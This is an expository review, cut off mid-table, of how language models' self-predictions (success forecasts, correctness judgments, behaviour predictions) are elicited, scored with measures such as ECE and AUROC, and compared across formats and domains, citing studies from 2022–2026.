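# Consistency of Language Models' Self-Predictions Across Question Formats and Task Domains

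## The three kinds of self-prediction and how they are scored

A language model is a computer program that writes text one token (usually a word or part of one) at a time, by assigning a probability to every possible next token and picking one. People can ask a model whether it will manage a task, what it would do in some situation, or whether the work it has just delivered is right. A self-prediction is any statement or score by which a model predicts or assesses its own success, behaviour or answers. Evaluators want to know whether the different kinds of self-prediction agree with each other, and whether they stay consistent when the wording, subject or task length changes.

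*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) opens with a software engineer who is considering giving the repair of a faulty login service to a coding agent, a language model that can read files, run commands and edit code on its own. The model estimated a 72% chance of success before work began, a 92% chance that the patch was correct once it was written, and an 85% chance after a further review with instructions to look for bugs, but the patch failed. The estimates came from a separate agent running on the same underlying model as the agent that wrote the code, so the "self" here is the model rather than a single session of it.

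The 72% is a success forecast, which is the probability a model gives, before attempting a task, that it will succeed. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, obtained such forecasts by showing a model a Python programming problem, telling it not to solve the problem yet, and asking "how likely is it that you would solve it correctly?" The model had to reply with only a percentage. Some models reason privately before they reply, so the experimenters set the reasoning allowance for these models to zero. Otherwise a model could have solved the problem before giving its forecast.

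The 92% is a correctness judgment, which is the probability a model gives, after attempting a task, that its finished work is correct. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues had the model edit a codebase to fix a bug. After it said it was finished, they asked it, "Please estimate the likelihood that your edits have resolved the issue."

A behaviour prediction is a model's statement of what it would do in a described situation, which the evaluator checks against what it does. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) used prompts that began "Suppose you were asked the following", gave a task such as continuing the sequence 1, 4, 6, and asked whether the output would be an even or an odd number. In a separate conversation, they gave the model only the sequence and checked its output against the prediction. They asked for a property of the output because a model could reproduce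 the output itself by ignoring the opening words and doing the task. A behaviour prediction can be good even if the model does the task incorrectly, as when a model reliably makes a mistake in long division and correctly predicts which wrong digit it will write.

Two abbreviations common in this literature, P(IK) and P(True), come from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study of models with up to 52 billion parameters at the AI company Anthropic. P(IK) is the probability a model assigns to "I know", meaning that it will answer a given question correctly. Because the model makes this prediction before any answer is given, P(IK) is a success forecast. The study sampled 30 answers to each question and used the fraction that were correct as the true P(IK), so 20 correct answers gave a value of two thirds. This fraction can overstate what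 a model knows. For example, a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 is right about three times in four if it picks at random. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a specific answer being correct. The model gets the question, a proposed answer and two options, (A) True and (B) False, and P(True) is the probability it gives to (A). When the proposed answer is the model's own, P(True) is a correctness judgment.

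Kadavath and colleagues noted that P(True) is about the world, since whether George Washington was the first president does not depend on who proposed that answer, while P(IK) is about the model. A P(IK) predictor they trained only on trivia could still rank arithmetic and code questions to some extent, though its probabilities there were often poorly calibrated. Kaddour and colleagues extended P(IK) to agents as P(IS), the probability that "I succeed", and wrote it as P(agent succeeds on task t | I), where I is the information available when the question is asked. Before the attempt, I includes the task description and the existing code, and afterwards it also includes the patch.

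### Ways of getting a self-prediction out of a model

After choosing one of these three kinds, an evaluator must choose an elicitation format, the procedure that turns the model's state or output into something scorable. The most common format is a stated number. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), the experimenters show the model the question and its full response, ask for a confidence score from 0 to 100, and divide the score by 100. This format works on any model with a text interface, but the numbers tend to cluster. *Language Models Prefer What They Know* (Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang, 2025) tries a different format for this reason, citing earlier work in which GPT-4 gave a score of 0.9 to half the examples across 12 datasets.

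A yes-or-no prediction is even less precise, which is sometimes useful. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) compares models from different companies, and a stated 80% may not mean the same thing for each company's model, so it relies on questions like "Can you answer this without the context paragraph?"

Shrivastava and colleagues showed the model two questions at a time and asked, "Which question are you more confident in answering correctly?" They paired each question with a number of others drawn at random and treated the choices as match results. One of their scoring rules, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each question i a strength s_i, assumes that question i beats question j with probability s_i / (s_i + s_j), and finds the strengths that best fit all the results. These strengths only rank the questions, and even a model that failed every question would produce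 a ranking, so this format cannot by itself show that a model overestimates its accuracy.

Other formats derive confidence from token probabilities instead of asking the model to state it in words. Token-probability confidence uses the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes the usual calculation, which multiplies the probabilities of all T tokens and takes the T-th root of the product so that long answers don't always get low scores. The result measures confidence in a particular wording, so "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" split the probability between them even though they are the same answer. P(True) avoids this problem by using the probability of a single token, the label of the option "True".

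Sampling agreement is the share of repeated answers that match. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked the model each question three more times and counted how many of the new answers matched the original, so the score can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The idea is that a model that knows the answer will repeat it, but models also repeat entrenched mistakes.

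An evaluator with access to a model's internals can train a classifier on them. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) fitted a linear probe to h, the list of numbers that represents the model's internal state at the last token of a prompt. The probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers and maps it to the range 0 to 1 to predict whether the answer is correct. The same method works before and after the model answers. It requires a set of questions with the model's answers already marked right or wrong. It also requires access to the internals, so Kale could use it on five open models but had to rely on the confidence numbers stated by GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

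In the last format, the model makes a decision that can lose money. Barkan and colleagues offered models contracts that paid $1 for correct code and charged $1 for incorrect code, with the option to decline. If p is the chance of success, accepting is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars on average, so a model that maximizes average profit should accept whenever p exceeds 0.5. A cautious model will accept only at a higher p. The decision therefore depends on both the model's confidence and its appetite for risk, and it gives a bound on that confidence rather than the specific value a stated number would give.

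### Scoring ten forecasts

Suppose a model forecasts its chance of success on each of ten tasks and then attempts them. It succeeds at three, which it had forecast at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. It fails at seven, which it had forecast at 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6.

Overconfidence is the mean predicted success rate minus the actual one. The ten forecasts average 0.75 and the actual success rate is 0.30, so overconfidence is 0.45.

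Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. About 80% of the tasks forecast at 0.8 should succeed, for example. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, the evaluator sorts the forecasts into bins, takes the absolute difference between the mean forecast and the success rate in each bin, and averages these gaps, weighting each bin by its number of forecasts. Here the four forecast values can serve as bins. One of the two tasks at 0.9 succeeded, a gap of 0.40. One of three succeeded at 0.8 and one of three at 0.7, for gaps of 0.47 and 0.37. Neither of the two at 0.6 succeeded, a gap of 0.60. The weighted average is 0.45, which equals the overconfidence because the forecasts were too high in every bin. If the forecasts in some bins had been too low, the errors would have partly cancelled in the overconfidence figure but not in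 the ECE.

Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate successes from failures, regardless of how high or low the forecasts are overall. Psychologists call this metacognitive sensitivity, and *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey, also distinguishes it from calibration. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It can be calculated by pairing every success with every failure, so three successes and seven failures make 21 pairs. A pair scores one point if the success had the higher forecast, half a point for a tie, and nothing if the failure had the higher forecast. AUROC is the total points divided by the number of pairs, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

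| Forecast for the success | Failures with a lower forecast | Failures with the same forecast | Failures with a higher forecast | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 6.5 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5.0 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Total | 12 | 5 | 4 | 14.5 |

The AUROC is 14.5/21, or 0.69. The model's forecasts are far too optimistic, but they carry some information about which tasks it will succeed at.

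Calibration can improve while discrimination stays the same or gets worse. Subtracting 0.45 from each of the ten forecasts removes the overconfidence and lowers the ECE from 0.45 to 0.07, but the AUROC stays at 0.69 because the order of the forecasts has not changed. If the model instead forecast 0.30 for every task, the ECE would be zero, but the AUROC would be 0.5 because all 21 pairs would tie. Shrivastava and colleagues rejected ECE as their main measure for this reason. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress another weakness, that the ECE depends on the bins. Putting the forecasts lowered by 0.45 in one large bin instead of four reduces the ECE from 0.07 to zero.

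Many studies also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome (1 for a success, 0 for a failure). Both faults raise the score. The ten original forecasts score 0.39, which is worse than the 0.25 a model would get by answering 0.5 every time.

Ten tasks are too few to draw firm conclusions from these results. For example, if the model had forecast 0.9 instead of 0.7 for its third success, the AUROC would have been 0.86.

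The pattern in the example also occurs in practice. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. They set aside 13 that turned out to be already solved or badly stated. On the remaining 87, the mean forecast was 0.617, but the model settled only nine, a rate of 0.103. The ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score was 0.351, again worse than a constant forecast of 0.5 would score, but the AUROC was 0.714. The ranking was useful in practice, since the model settled 24% of the 17 conjectures with forecasts of 0.75 or more, against 7% of the rest. However, the AUROC is uncertain because it rests on only nine successes. A list of problems that a model rates highly will also tend to include those it has overrated,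 so the gap between forecasts and results might be narrower on problems that someone else had picked.

Most behaviour predictions are plain answers, such as "even" or "odd", with no probability attached, so they need a different scoring method. Binder and colleagues measure the predictions' accuracy and compare it with the accuracy of always guessing the model's most common response. If a model continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, always predicting "even" is right 80% of the time but shows no insight into any particular case.

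### Why agreement matters

In practice, people seldom have the measure they need, so they use another in its place. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures. Anyone using these models has to rely on the confidence they express. For coding agents, Kaddour and colleagues describe accepting a patch automatically when the correctness judgment is high and sending it to a human reviewer when it is low. A developer might then also use a high judgment on one patch to decide whether the agent gets the next task. But that decision requires a success forecast for a problem the model has not yet attempted, and a judgment about finished work can replace that forecast only if the two are correlated.

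Agreement is the degree to which two measures rank or rate the same items alike, whether or not either is accurate. The forecast and the judgment on the login service agreed that the repair would probably hold, and both were wrong. Two sets of forecasts can also have equal scores without agreeing. If we shuffle the seven forecasts for the failures in the ten-task example, so that the failure once rated 0.9 now has 0.6 and another has the 0.9, then overconfidence, ECE, Brier score and AUROC all stay the same, but an engineer with time to check only the doubtful tasks would check different ones.

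## Deciding what should agree before comparing measures

Two measures need to agree only if they have the same target, meaning the outcome that would show each to be right or wrong. In the login-service example, the forecast was about a repair that did not exist yet, while the first judgment was about a particular patch, so the 20-point gap between them is not in itself an inconsistency. An evaluator therefore has to identify each measure's target before calculating any correlation.

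### Forecasts and judgments have different targets

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains models to state their confidence before and after reasoning, and defines these as different conditional probabilities. Let x be the question, z the model's reasoning, ŷ its final answer, and c the result (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not). The success forecast, made before reasoning, estimates P(c = 1 | x), which averages over all the answers the model might give. The correctness judgment, made after reasoning, estimates P(c = 1 | x, z, ŷ), which concerns one answer and the reasoning behind it. In training, *CALIBER* scores the forecast against the share of repeated attempts that succeeded and the judgment against the result of the single attempt.

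Suppose a model solves a question in six of ten attempts. The ideal forecast is 0.6 for every attempt, while the ideal judgment is 1 after each correct answer and 0 after each wrong one. The forecast and the judgment differ by at least 0.4 on every attempt, even though neither is mistaken.

Flawless forecasts and flawless judgments would still correlate across many questions, but usually not perfectly. Let p be the model's true success rate on a question, which a flawless forecast matches, and let c be the result of one attempt (1 if correct, 0 if not), which a flawless judgment matches. The average of c at any given p is p, so the covariance between p and c equals the variance of p, and their correlation is the standard deviation of p divided by that of c. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this is 0.289/0.5, or 0.58. A model whose forecasts and judgments correlate at 0.58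 might therefore have perfect self-knowledge. The ceiling depends on how success rates are distributed, and it rises to 1 if the model solves each question either always or never, so finding it for a real model takes several attempts per question.

Finlay and colleagues also trained models with the two targets swapped. In their 30-billion-parameter model, the swap raised the ECE of the later confidence from 0.025 to 0.143 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 0.111 to 0.256 on trivia. On mathematics problems like those used in training, their smaller model did slightly better with the swapped targets (0.024 against 0.028), so the evidence for matching comes mostly from unfamiliar questions.

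Sampling agreement differs from these measures because it measures whether the model repeats its answers, right or wrong. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) tests whether a trained model's stated confidence follows accuracy or consistency more closely. It subtracts the correlation between confidence and consistency from the correlation between confidence and accuracy, so a positive result means that confidence follows accuracy more closely.

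A behaviour prediction need not be about success, as in the long-division example. Correlating a prediction that the digit will be 7 with a success forecast of 0.1 makes no sense. An evaluator can only compare skill, by checking whether the models that predict their behaviour well also forecast their success well.

Two measures of the same human judgment can disagree when they score it against different tests. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) asked people general-information questions and had them predict, for each answer they could not recall, whether they would know it on a later test. The researchers scored these predictions against a recognition test and a perceptual identification test. People's accuracy at predicting one test did not correlate significantly with their accuracy at predicting the other.

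### Agreement in level, in ranking and item by item

Suppose two measures share a target, such as stated confidence and token-probability confidence in the same four answers. The stated values are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. If the token-probability values are 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, both measures rank the answers in the same order, but their averages differ by 0.3. If the token-probability values are instead 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the averages match but the ranking is reversed. Item-by-item agreement is how close the two numbers are on each answer, and the mean absolute difference is a simple way to score it. That difference is 0.3 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, so the measures appear closer when their rankings are reversed.

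The kind of agreement that matters depends on how the predictions will be used. A developer who accepts every patch with confidence above 0.9 needs the confidence levels to match, while one who sends the ten least confident patches to a reviewer needs only the ranking to match.

Agreement between yes-or-no formats needs a correction for chance. If a model answers "yes, I can do this" to 90% of questions in each of two formats, the answers will match on 82% of questions even if they are unrelated (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, divides the observed agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. An observed match of 86% gives a kappa of only (0.86 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22.

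The evaluator must also state whether the correlation is across questions or across models. Two formats may rank questions similarly within one model, but this does not show whether the models with the highest AUROC in one format also have the highest AUROC in the other. Testing that requires a correlation across many models.

### Why accuracy does not guarantee agreement

It seems natural that two measures which both track the truth should track each other. Mathematically, they need not. Let T be the outcome, and let a and b be the correlations of measures X and Y with it. With everything scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, each measure splits into a part that follows the outcome and an error that does not:

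X = aT + √(1 − a²) U

Y = bT + √(1 − b²) V

The correlation between X and Y is then ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) × corr(U, V). The correlation between the errors, corr(U, V), can take any value from −1 to 1, so the correlation between X and Y can lie anywhere within ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

| Correlation of each measure with the outcome | Approximate AUROC | Agreement if the errors are unrelated | Possible agreement |
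|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.09 | −0.82 to 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.49 | −0.02 to 1.00 |
| 0.9 | above 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.62 to 1.00 |

The values in the AUROC column hold when half the attempts succeed and confidence follows bell curves of equal width for successes and failures. Under those conditions, two measures with the same AUROC must each score about 0.92 before their accuracy alone guarantees that they correlate positively. The forecasts for the geometry conjectures had an AUROC of 0.714, far below that.

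Two measures that each correlate only 0.3 with the outcome can still agree perfectly if they make the same errors. This could happen if both rise whenever an answer sounds fluent. High agreement is therefore no evidence of accuracy, and an evaluator should report each measure's relation to the outcome alongside the agreement between them.

### Noise, rounding and uninformative answers

Random noise in either measure pulls their correlation towards zero, because it adds to that measure's variance but not to the covariance between the two. Researchers usually quantify noise with reliability, the correlation between two repetitions of the same measure. The observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. A true correlation of 0.8 between measures with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 therefore gives an observed correlation of 0.8 × √(0.5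 × 0.6), or about 0.44.

An evaluator who knows the reliabilities can correct the observed correlation for noise, though with few items the corrected figure is unstable and can exceed 1. The repeated measurements used to estimate reliability also have to vary something relevant. A model set to always pick the most probable token will usually return the same number to the same prompt, which looks like perfect reliability, so it is better to reword the request each time. Studies of behaviour prediction face a similar limit, called a noise ceiling, because a model's behaviour varies between runs.

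Errors in marking answers can change how models rank, as well as weaken correlations. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) compared how much information four small open models' token probabilities carried about correctness. In the first versions of the study, the automatic marker missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, mostly where the right answer was part of a longer sentence. With corrected marks, Mistral's confidence fell from the most informative of the four to third. The marker had penalised some models more than others, which the attenuation formula cannot correct for.

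Rounding is a problem specific to stated numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for confidence on the usual scale from 0 to 100 and found that each used only 15 to 28 different values. Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. At least 47% of all pairs of its questions must therefore tie (0.684 squared), and tied pairs give no information about ranking. If a model nearly always says 95 in two formats, the formats will also agree closely in level and item by item, even though neither provides much information about any particular answer.

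Dai and Wang got somewhat better results from a scale of 0 to 20. They measured an efficiency ratio, which equals 1 when a model's confidence ratings reflect all the information available to it about whether its answers are correct. The ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for LLaMA-4-Maverick. Cacioli argues that this ratio is not well defined for open-ended questions, which make up one of Dai and Wang's three datasets. The shorter scale is worth trying, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. Models told to use a scale from 60 to 100 still gave ratings bunched near the top.

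Some models give such uniform answers that an evaluator should exclude them before comparing measures. Cacioli (2026), in *Before You Interpret the Profile*, borrows this screening from clinical questionnaires, which include checks for people who agree with everything or exaggerate their symptoms. Twenty models answered questions, then chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer and whether to bet on it. The screen rejects a model that keeps at least 95% of its wrong answers, withdraws at least half of its right ones, withdraws right answers more often than wrong ones, or withdraws at least half of the answers that nearly all models keep.

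The screen rejected four of the 20 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among the other 16, the average correlation between keeping an answer and its being correct was 0.18, and the correlation was significant in 14 of them. However, Cacioli set the thresholds using the same 20 models. Of eight artificial response patterns, the screen passed one that kept 80% of answers at random and so carried no information. Correlating confidence directly with correctness catches that case.

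DeepSeek-R1 failed for a different reason. It withdrew 95% of its correct answers, and it both withdrew and bet on about a third of all items, a contradiction that no other model produced on more than 0.6%. Its decisions to keep an answer correlated at −0.80 with correctness, so a user could predict correctness fairly well by reversing them. Averaging R1 with the other models would hide this and distort their results, so it is best to report such a model separately.

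### Comparing subjects and formats in one grid

Convergent validity means that measures of the same thing correlate strongly with one another. Discriminant validity means that they correlate less strongly with measures of other things. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced a way to check both at once by measuring each of several traits with each of several methods and putting all the correlations in a grid.

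Here is an invented grid for self-prediction. An evaluator asks 60 models questions in history and mathematics, and measures their confidence in each answer in two ways: as a number the model states, and as the agreement among repeated samples. The evaluator then calculates each model's AUROC for every combination of subject and confidence measure. Each figure in the grid is the correlation between two sets of AUROCs across the 60 models. The figures on the diagonal are reliabilities, found by repeating the same measurement with new questions.

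| | History, stated | Mathematics, stated | History, sampling | Mathematics, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History, stated | 0.85 | | | |
| Mathematics, stated | 0.65 | 0.80 | | |
| History, sampling | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.82 | |
| Mathematics, sampling | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which applies such a grid to assessments of physical strain at work, lists the rules for reading it. The reliabilities should be the highest figures, as they are here. The correlations between different formats in the same subject (0.30 and 0.35) should exceed those that share neither subject nor format (0.20 and 0.18), and they do, slightly. They should also exceed the correlations between different subjects in the same format (0.65 and 0.60), but they are far lower. How well a model's stated numbers work in history is a much better guide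 to how well they work in mathematics than to how well its sampling agreement works in history.

Correcting for reliability raises the 0.30 to 0.36 and the 0.65 to 0.79, so noise does not explain the gap between them. A general ability to self-assess would also make the history and mathematics measures correlate, but it should raise every correlation in the grid, including the two between measures that share neither subject nor format. Those two are the lowest, so the pattern fits two format-specific skills or habits better than one general ability.

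Even a correlation of 0.20 might reflect something other than self-assessment. Larger models tend to do better at everything, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) finds that statistical factors meant to capture models' abilities often reflect model size instead. Liu and colleagues point out that AUROC also varies with task performance. The evaluator should therefore check whether the pattern holds among models of similar size and accuracy.

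Real benchmark scores show the same sort of format effect. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. For three groups of benchmarks (reasoning, comprehension and refusal), they tested whether a shared concept or a shared score format better predicted that two benchmarks would rank the models alike. Format had a coefficient of 0.275 and concept 0.138. When they classified format only by whether a language model marked the benchmark, its coefficient rose to 0.526 and concept had no positive effect. The scores cover task performance and safety rather than confidence, so the study shows that format could also affect measures of self-prediction but doesn't test whether it does.

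But language models can pass the grid's tests. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) used several methods to measure six personality facets in models playing assigned characters. Measures of the same facet by different methods had an average correlation of 0.73, and 68% of 360 tests met all of the study's criteria. Respectfulness passed every time, while intellectual curiosity was among the weakest facets. A single verdict on a whole grid can therefore hide that some measures are good and others bad.

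### Low agreement between measures in people

Psychologists faced this problem before language models existed. In *Do Different Metamemory Judgments Tap the Same Underlying Aspects of Memory?* (1990), Leonesio and Nelson had people judge how easy items would be to learn, how well they had learned them, and whether they would recognise answers they could not recall. The judgments correlated only weakly with one another, which is evidence against the idea that people base all three on a single sense of how strong a memory is. However, in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* (2020), Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues point out that small samples and mismatched tasks can hide a general ability. They tested 181 people on four similarly built tasks and found considerable overlap in metacognitive ability across them.

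Doctors can measure anosognosia, a patient's unawareness of their own deficits, by rating it after an interview, comparing the patient's questionnaire answers with a relative's, or asking patients to rate their own performance on a test. Tondelli, Barbarulo and colleagues (2018) used all three methods on 27 patients in *Neural Correlates of Anosognosia in Alzheimer's Disease and Mild Cognitive Impairment*. Clinicians' ratings had a correlation of 0.61 with the gap between patients' and relatives' answers. Of the ten correlations between these two measures and five self-rated tests, only one was significant, at 0.59. They also summarise an earlier study of 92 patients, in which the first two methods likewise agreed with each other but not with self-rated performance.

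That correlation of 0.59 also shows how two measures can agree because both are related to a third. The researchers calculated the self-rating score by subtracting a patient's result on a test of executive function from the patient's own rating, so a lower result raised the score even if the rating stayed the same. The questionnaire gap was also larger in patients who did badly on that test. The published correlations imply that the 0.59 falls to about −0.06 when test performance is held constant. Tondelli and colleagues still favour a single mechanism, because all the measures were associated with shrinkage in the same region of the brain, but 27 patients are too few to settle the question. Two overconfidence scores for a language model can agree for the same reason, since both contain the model's success rate.

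### Three readings of low agreement

Two self-predictions may disagree because they depend on separate skills or habits that a particular format or subject brings out, rather than on a single ability. They may also disagree because both measure one ability noisily, as Mazancieux and colleagues suspected of the older human results. Or both measures may be sound but assess different things. *Insight and executive functions in acquired brain injury*, a review, gives this last explanation for why patients' ability to notice errors as they made them did not correlate significantly with their general awareness of their condition. It attributes the two to different brain systems.

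Different evidence supports each reading. If noise explains the disagreement, the reliabilities will be low and the corrected correlation will be high. If the measures concern different things, each should predict its own target well, and their agreement should be close to the maximum that the targets allow, such as the 0.58 calculated above. If reliable measures with the same target still disagree after allowing for size and accuracy, that supports the idea that there is no single ability. A nonsignificant correlation alone supports none of these readings, because the sample may have been too small.

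The most direct test would collect a success forecast, a correctness judgment and a behaviour prediction from the same model on the same items. No known study does this. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026), the source of the keep-or-withdraw data, comes closest. It collected choices before answering and judgments afterwards, but no behaviour predictions. Before each of 72 questions, models could answer directly for full credit if correct, take a hint for half credit, or decline for a quarter. Across 20 models, the study reports a correlation of 0.17 between how often a model answered directly on these questions and how well its withdrawals picked out errors on other tasks.

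This figure is weak evidence about whether forecasts and judgments agree. It compares an average level with a discrimination score measured on different questions, and with 20 models the 95% interval runs from −0.29 to 0.57. Cacioli puts more weight on individual cases such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was better than any other model at identifying its errors after answering, but answered directly 98.6% of the time. However, Sonnet earned 91% of the available credit on those questions, and at that success rate a model with excellent foresight would also have answered nearly all of them directly.

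## Comparing ways of asking for confidence in the same answer

The simplest test of agreement keeps the question and the model's answer fixed and changes only how confidence is elicited, so every score is about whether the same answer is correct. Most such tests compare verbal confidence, which the model states in its text, with token-probability confidence. Earlier studies disagreed about which works better. Kim and Kang (2026) show in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* that the result can depend on how the evaluator reads the token probabilities.

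### One answer scored in several ways

Kim and Kang tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of short-answer questions, for 20 combinations of model and question set. In a single prompt, they asked each model for its best guess and the probability, from 0 to 1, that the guess was correct. They then marked each guess right or wrong and kept the guess, probability and mark fixed for the rest of the experiment.

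To get the token-probability confidence, the researchers fed the guess back into the model after a prompt and recorded the probability of each token in the guess, without having the model generate any new text. In one version, the prompt was only the question and the word "Answer:". In another, it was the full original prompt that had produced the guess.

Verbal confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.57 for token-probability confidence measured after the question alone and 0.76 when it was measured after the original prompt. Using the original prompt raised the token-probability AUROC in all 20 combinations. In eight of them, the better format changed from verbal to token-probability confidence, and the 95% intervals excluded a tie under both prompts.

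The average ECE of the token-probability confidence barely changed, from 0.309 to 0.308, but the direction of the errors did. The mean confidence was 0.15 after the question alone and fell below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations. After the original prompt, it was 0.73 and exceeded accuracy in all 20.

Most of the change in ranking came from an instruction to keep the guess short. Adding that instruction to the question, with no mention of confidence, raised the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.72. A likely reason is that a chat model often begins its answer to a plain question with a full sentence, so a bare name is an improbable opening even when the model knows the answer. The multiple-choice results fit this explanation, since both prompts asked for a single letter and changing the prompt moved the AUROC comparison by only 0.04 on average.

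The gap between the two formats is the verbal score minus the token-probability score. Changing the text before the answer moved this gap by an average of 0.287 in ECE and 0.189 in AUROC. The effects of the other choices, shown below, depended on which text came before the answer.

| Choice | ECE gap, question alone | ECE gap, original prompt | AUROC gap, question alone | AUROC gap, original prompt |
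|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring the reference answer instead of the model's own | 0.054 | 0.224 | 0.061 | 0.093 |
| Marking by exact match instead of partial match | 0.181 | 0.005 | 0.033 | 0.027 |
| Using only the first token's probability | 0.054 | 0.060 | 0.070 | 0.026 |
| Estimating ECE by another method | up to 0.027 | up to 0.010 | – | – |

Measuring the token probability of the reference answer is a mistake, because the verbal confidence and the correctness grade both concern the model's own answer. Using the reference answer can still make token-probability confidence look better. After the original prompt, it raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.783, because models gave the reference answer a much higher probability when they had answered correctly (0.46) than when they had not (0.11). This improvement has no practical value, because the reference answer isn't available when a model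 is in use.

Stricter marking lowers measured accuracy. After the question alone, the lower accuracy was closer to the token-probability confidence, which had been too low, and further from the verbal confidence, which had been too high. After the original prompt, both confidences had been too high, so the lower accuracy was further from both and the gap between their errors hardly changed.

Measuring confidence from only the first token loses information when different answers start the same way, as "George Washington" and "George Orwell" do. The problem is worse for models that reason before answering. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) uses two first-token measures and notes that neither gives the probability of such a model's final answer.

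Kim and Kang recommend reading the token probabilities in the prompt where the score will be used. When a model is deciding whether to give its own answer, that is the prompt that produced the answer. Token-probability confidence ranked answers better on average in that prompt. The effect of the prompt also appeared in models of up to 72 billion parameters, but Kim and Kang did not test closed models or reasoning before the answer.

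Verbal confidence also depends on how the answer is worded. In a further test, the researchers wrote an answer into the model's reply and had the model add only the probability. On trivia questions with several accepted answers, the main form of a correct answer received 0.114 more confidence than another accepted form. Across all four question sets, the main form received only 0.056 more than a wrong answer that another model had given. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that chat models are also more confident in an answer when it appears as their own reply than when the same answer appears in the user's message.

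### Agreement on individual answers

*Confidence Under the Hood* (Kumar, Morabito and colleagues, 2024), an early study of whether the two formats agree, measured the rank correlation between models' stated certainty and their token probabilities. GPT-4 had the highest average correlation of the models tested, at 0.42.

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.135 between the two formats across individual answers. The study used 30 open models and eight classification tasks, so the lower figure does not show that agreement has declined since GPT-4. Averaging each model's confidence over a whole task gave a correlation of 0.48. But the correlation was only 0.26 among base models and about zero among instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow instructions. Much of the 0.48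 therefore arose because instruction-tuned models had higher confidence scores in both formats.

Agreement was weak partly because instruction-tuned models often had token probabilities near 1 and stated confidence near the top of the scale, which left little variation to correlate. Correlations were higher for models whose stated confidence varied more, but the gap between their two scores was also larger. On a task about humorous misspellings of names, the two formats agreed well even though accuracy was low, perhaps because both scores reflected how familiar a name looked rather than whether the answer was correct.

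A model's stated confidence can also differ between verbal formats. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models to state their confidence as a number from 0 to 100 and as one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea". The correlation between the two was 0.126, below the 0.60 minimum they had set in advance for treating the formats as interchangeable. The number was 90 or higher in 87% of replies, so it could hardly have tracked the labels closely.

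Agreement between scales can be higher than it was for the small Qwen models. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares three scales for eliciting confidence: 0 to 9, 1 to 100, and low, medium or high. On competition mathematics, the three scales gave similar rankings of the markers that signal a proposed answer in a model's reasoning.

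### Stated numbers, P(True) and repeated answers

Meyer and colleagues compared three measures of confidence on 99 trivia questions, using DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model first gave an answer and a confidence number together. In a separate request, it estimated the probability that its answer was true. The researchers call this estimate P(True), but they had the model state it as a number because they had no access to token probabilities. The third measure was the answer's agreement with three repeated answers.

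| Format | DeepSeek AUROC | DeepSeek ECE | Sonnet AUROC | Sonnet ECE |
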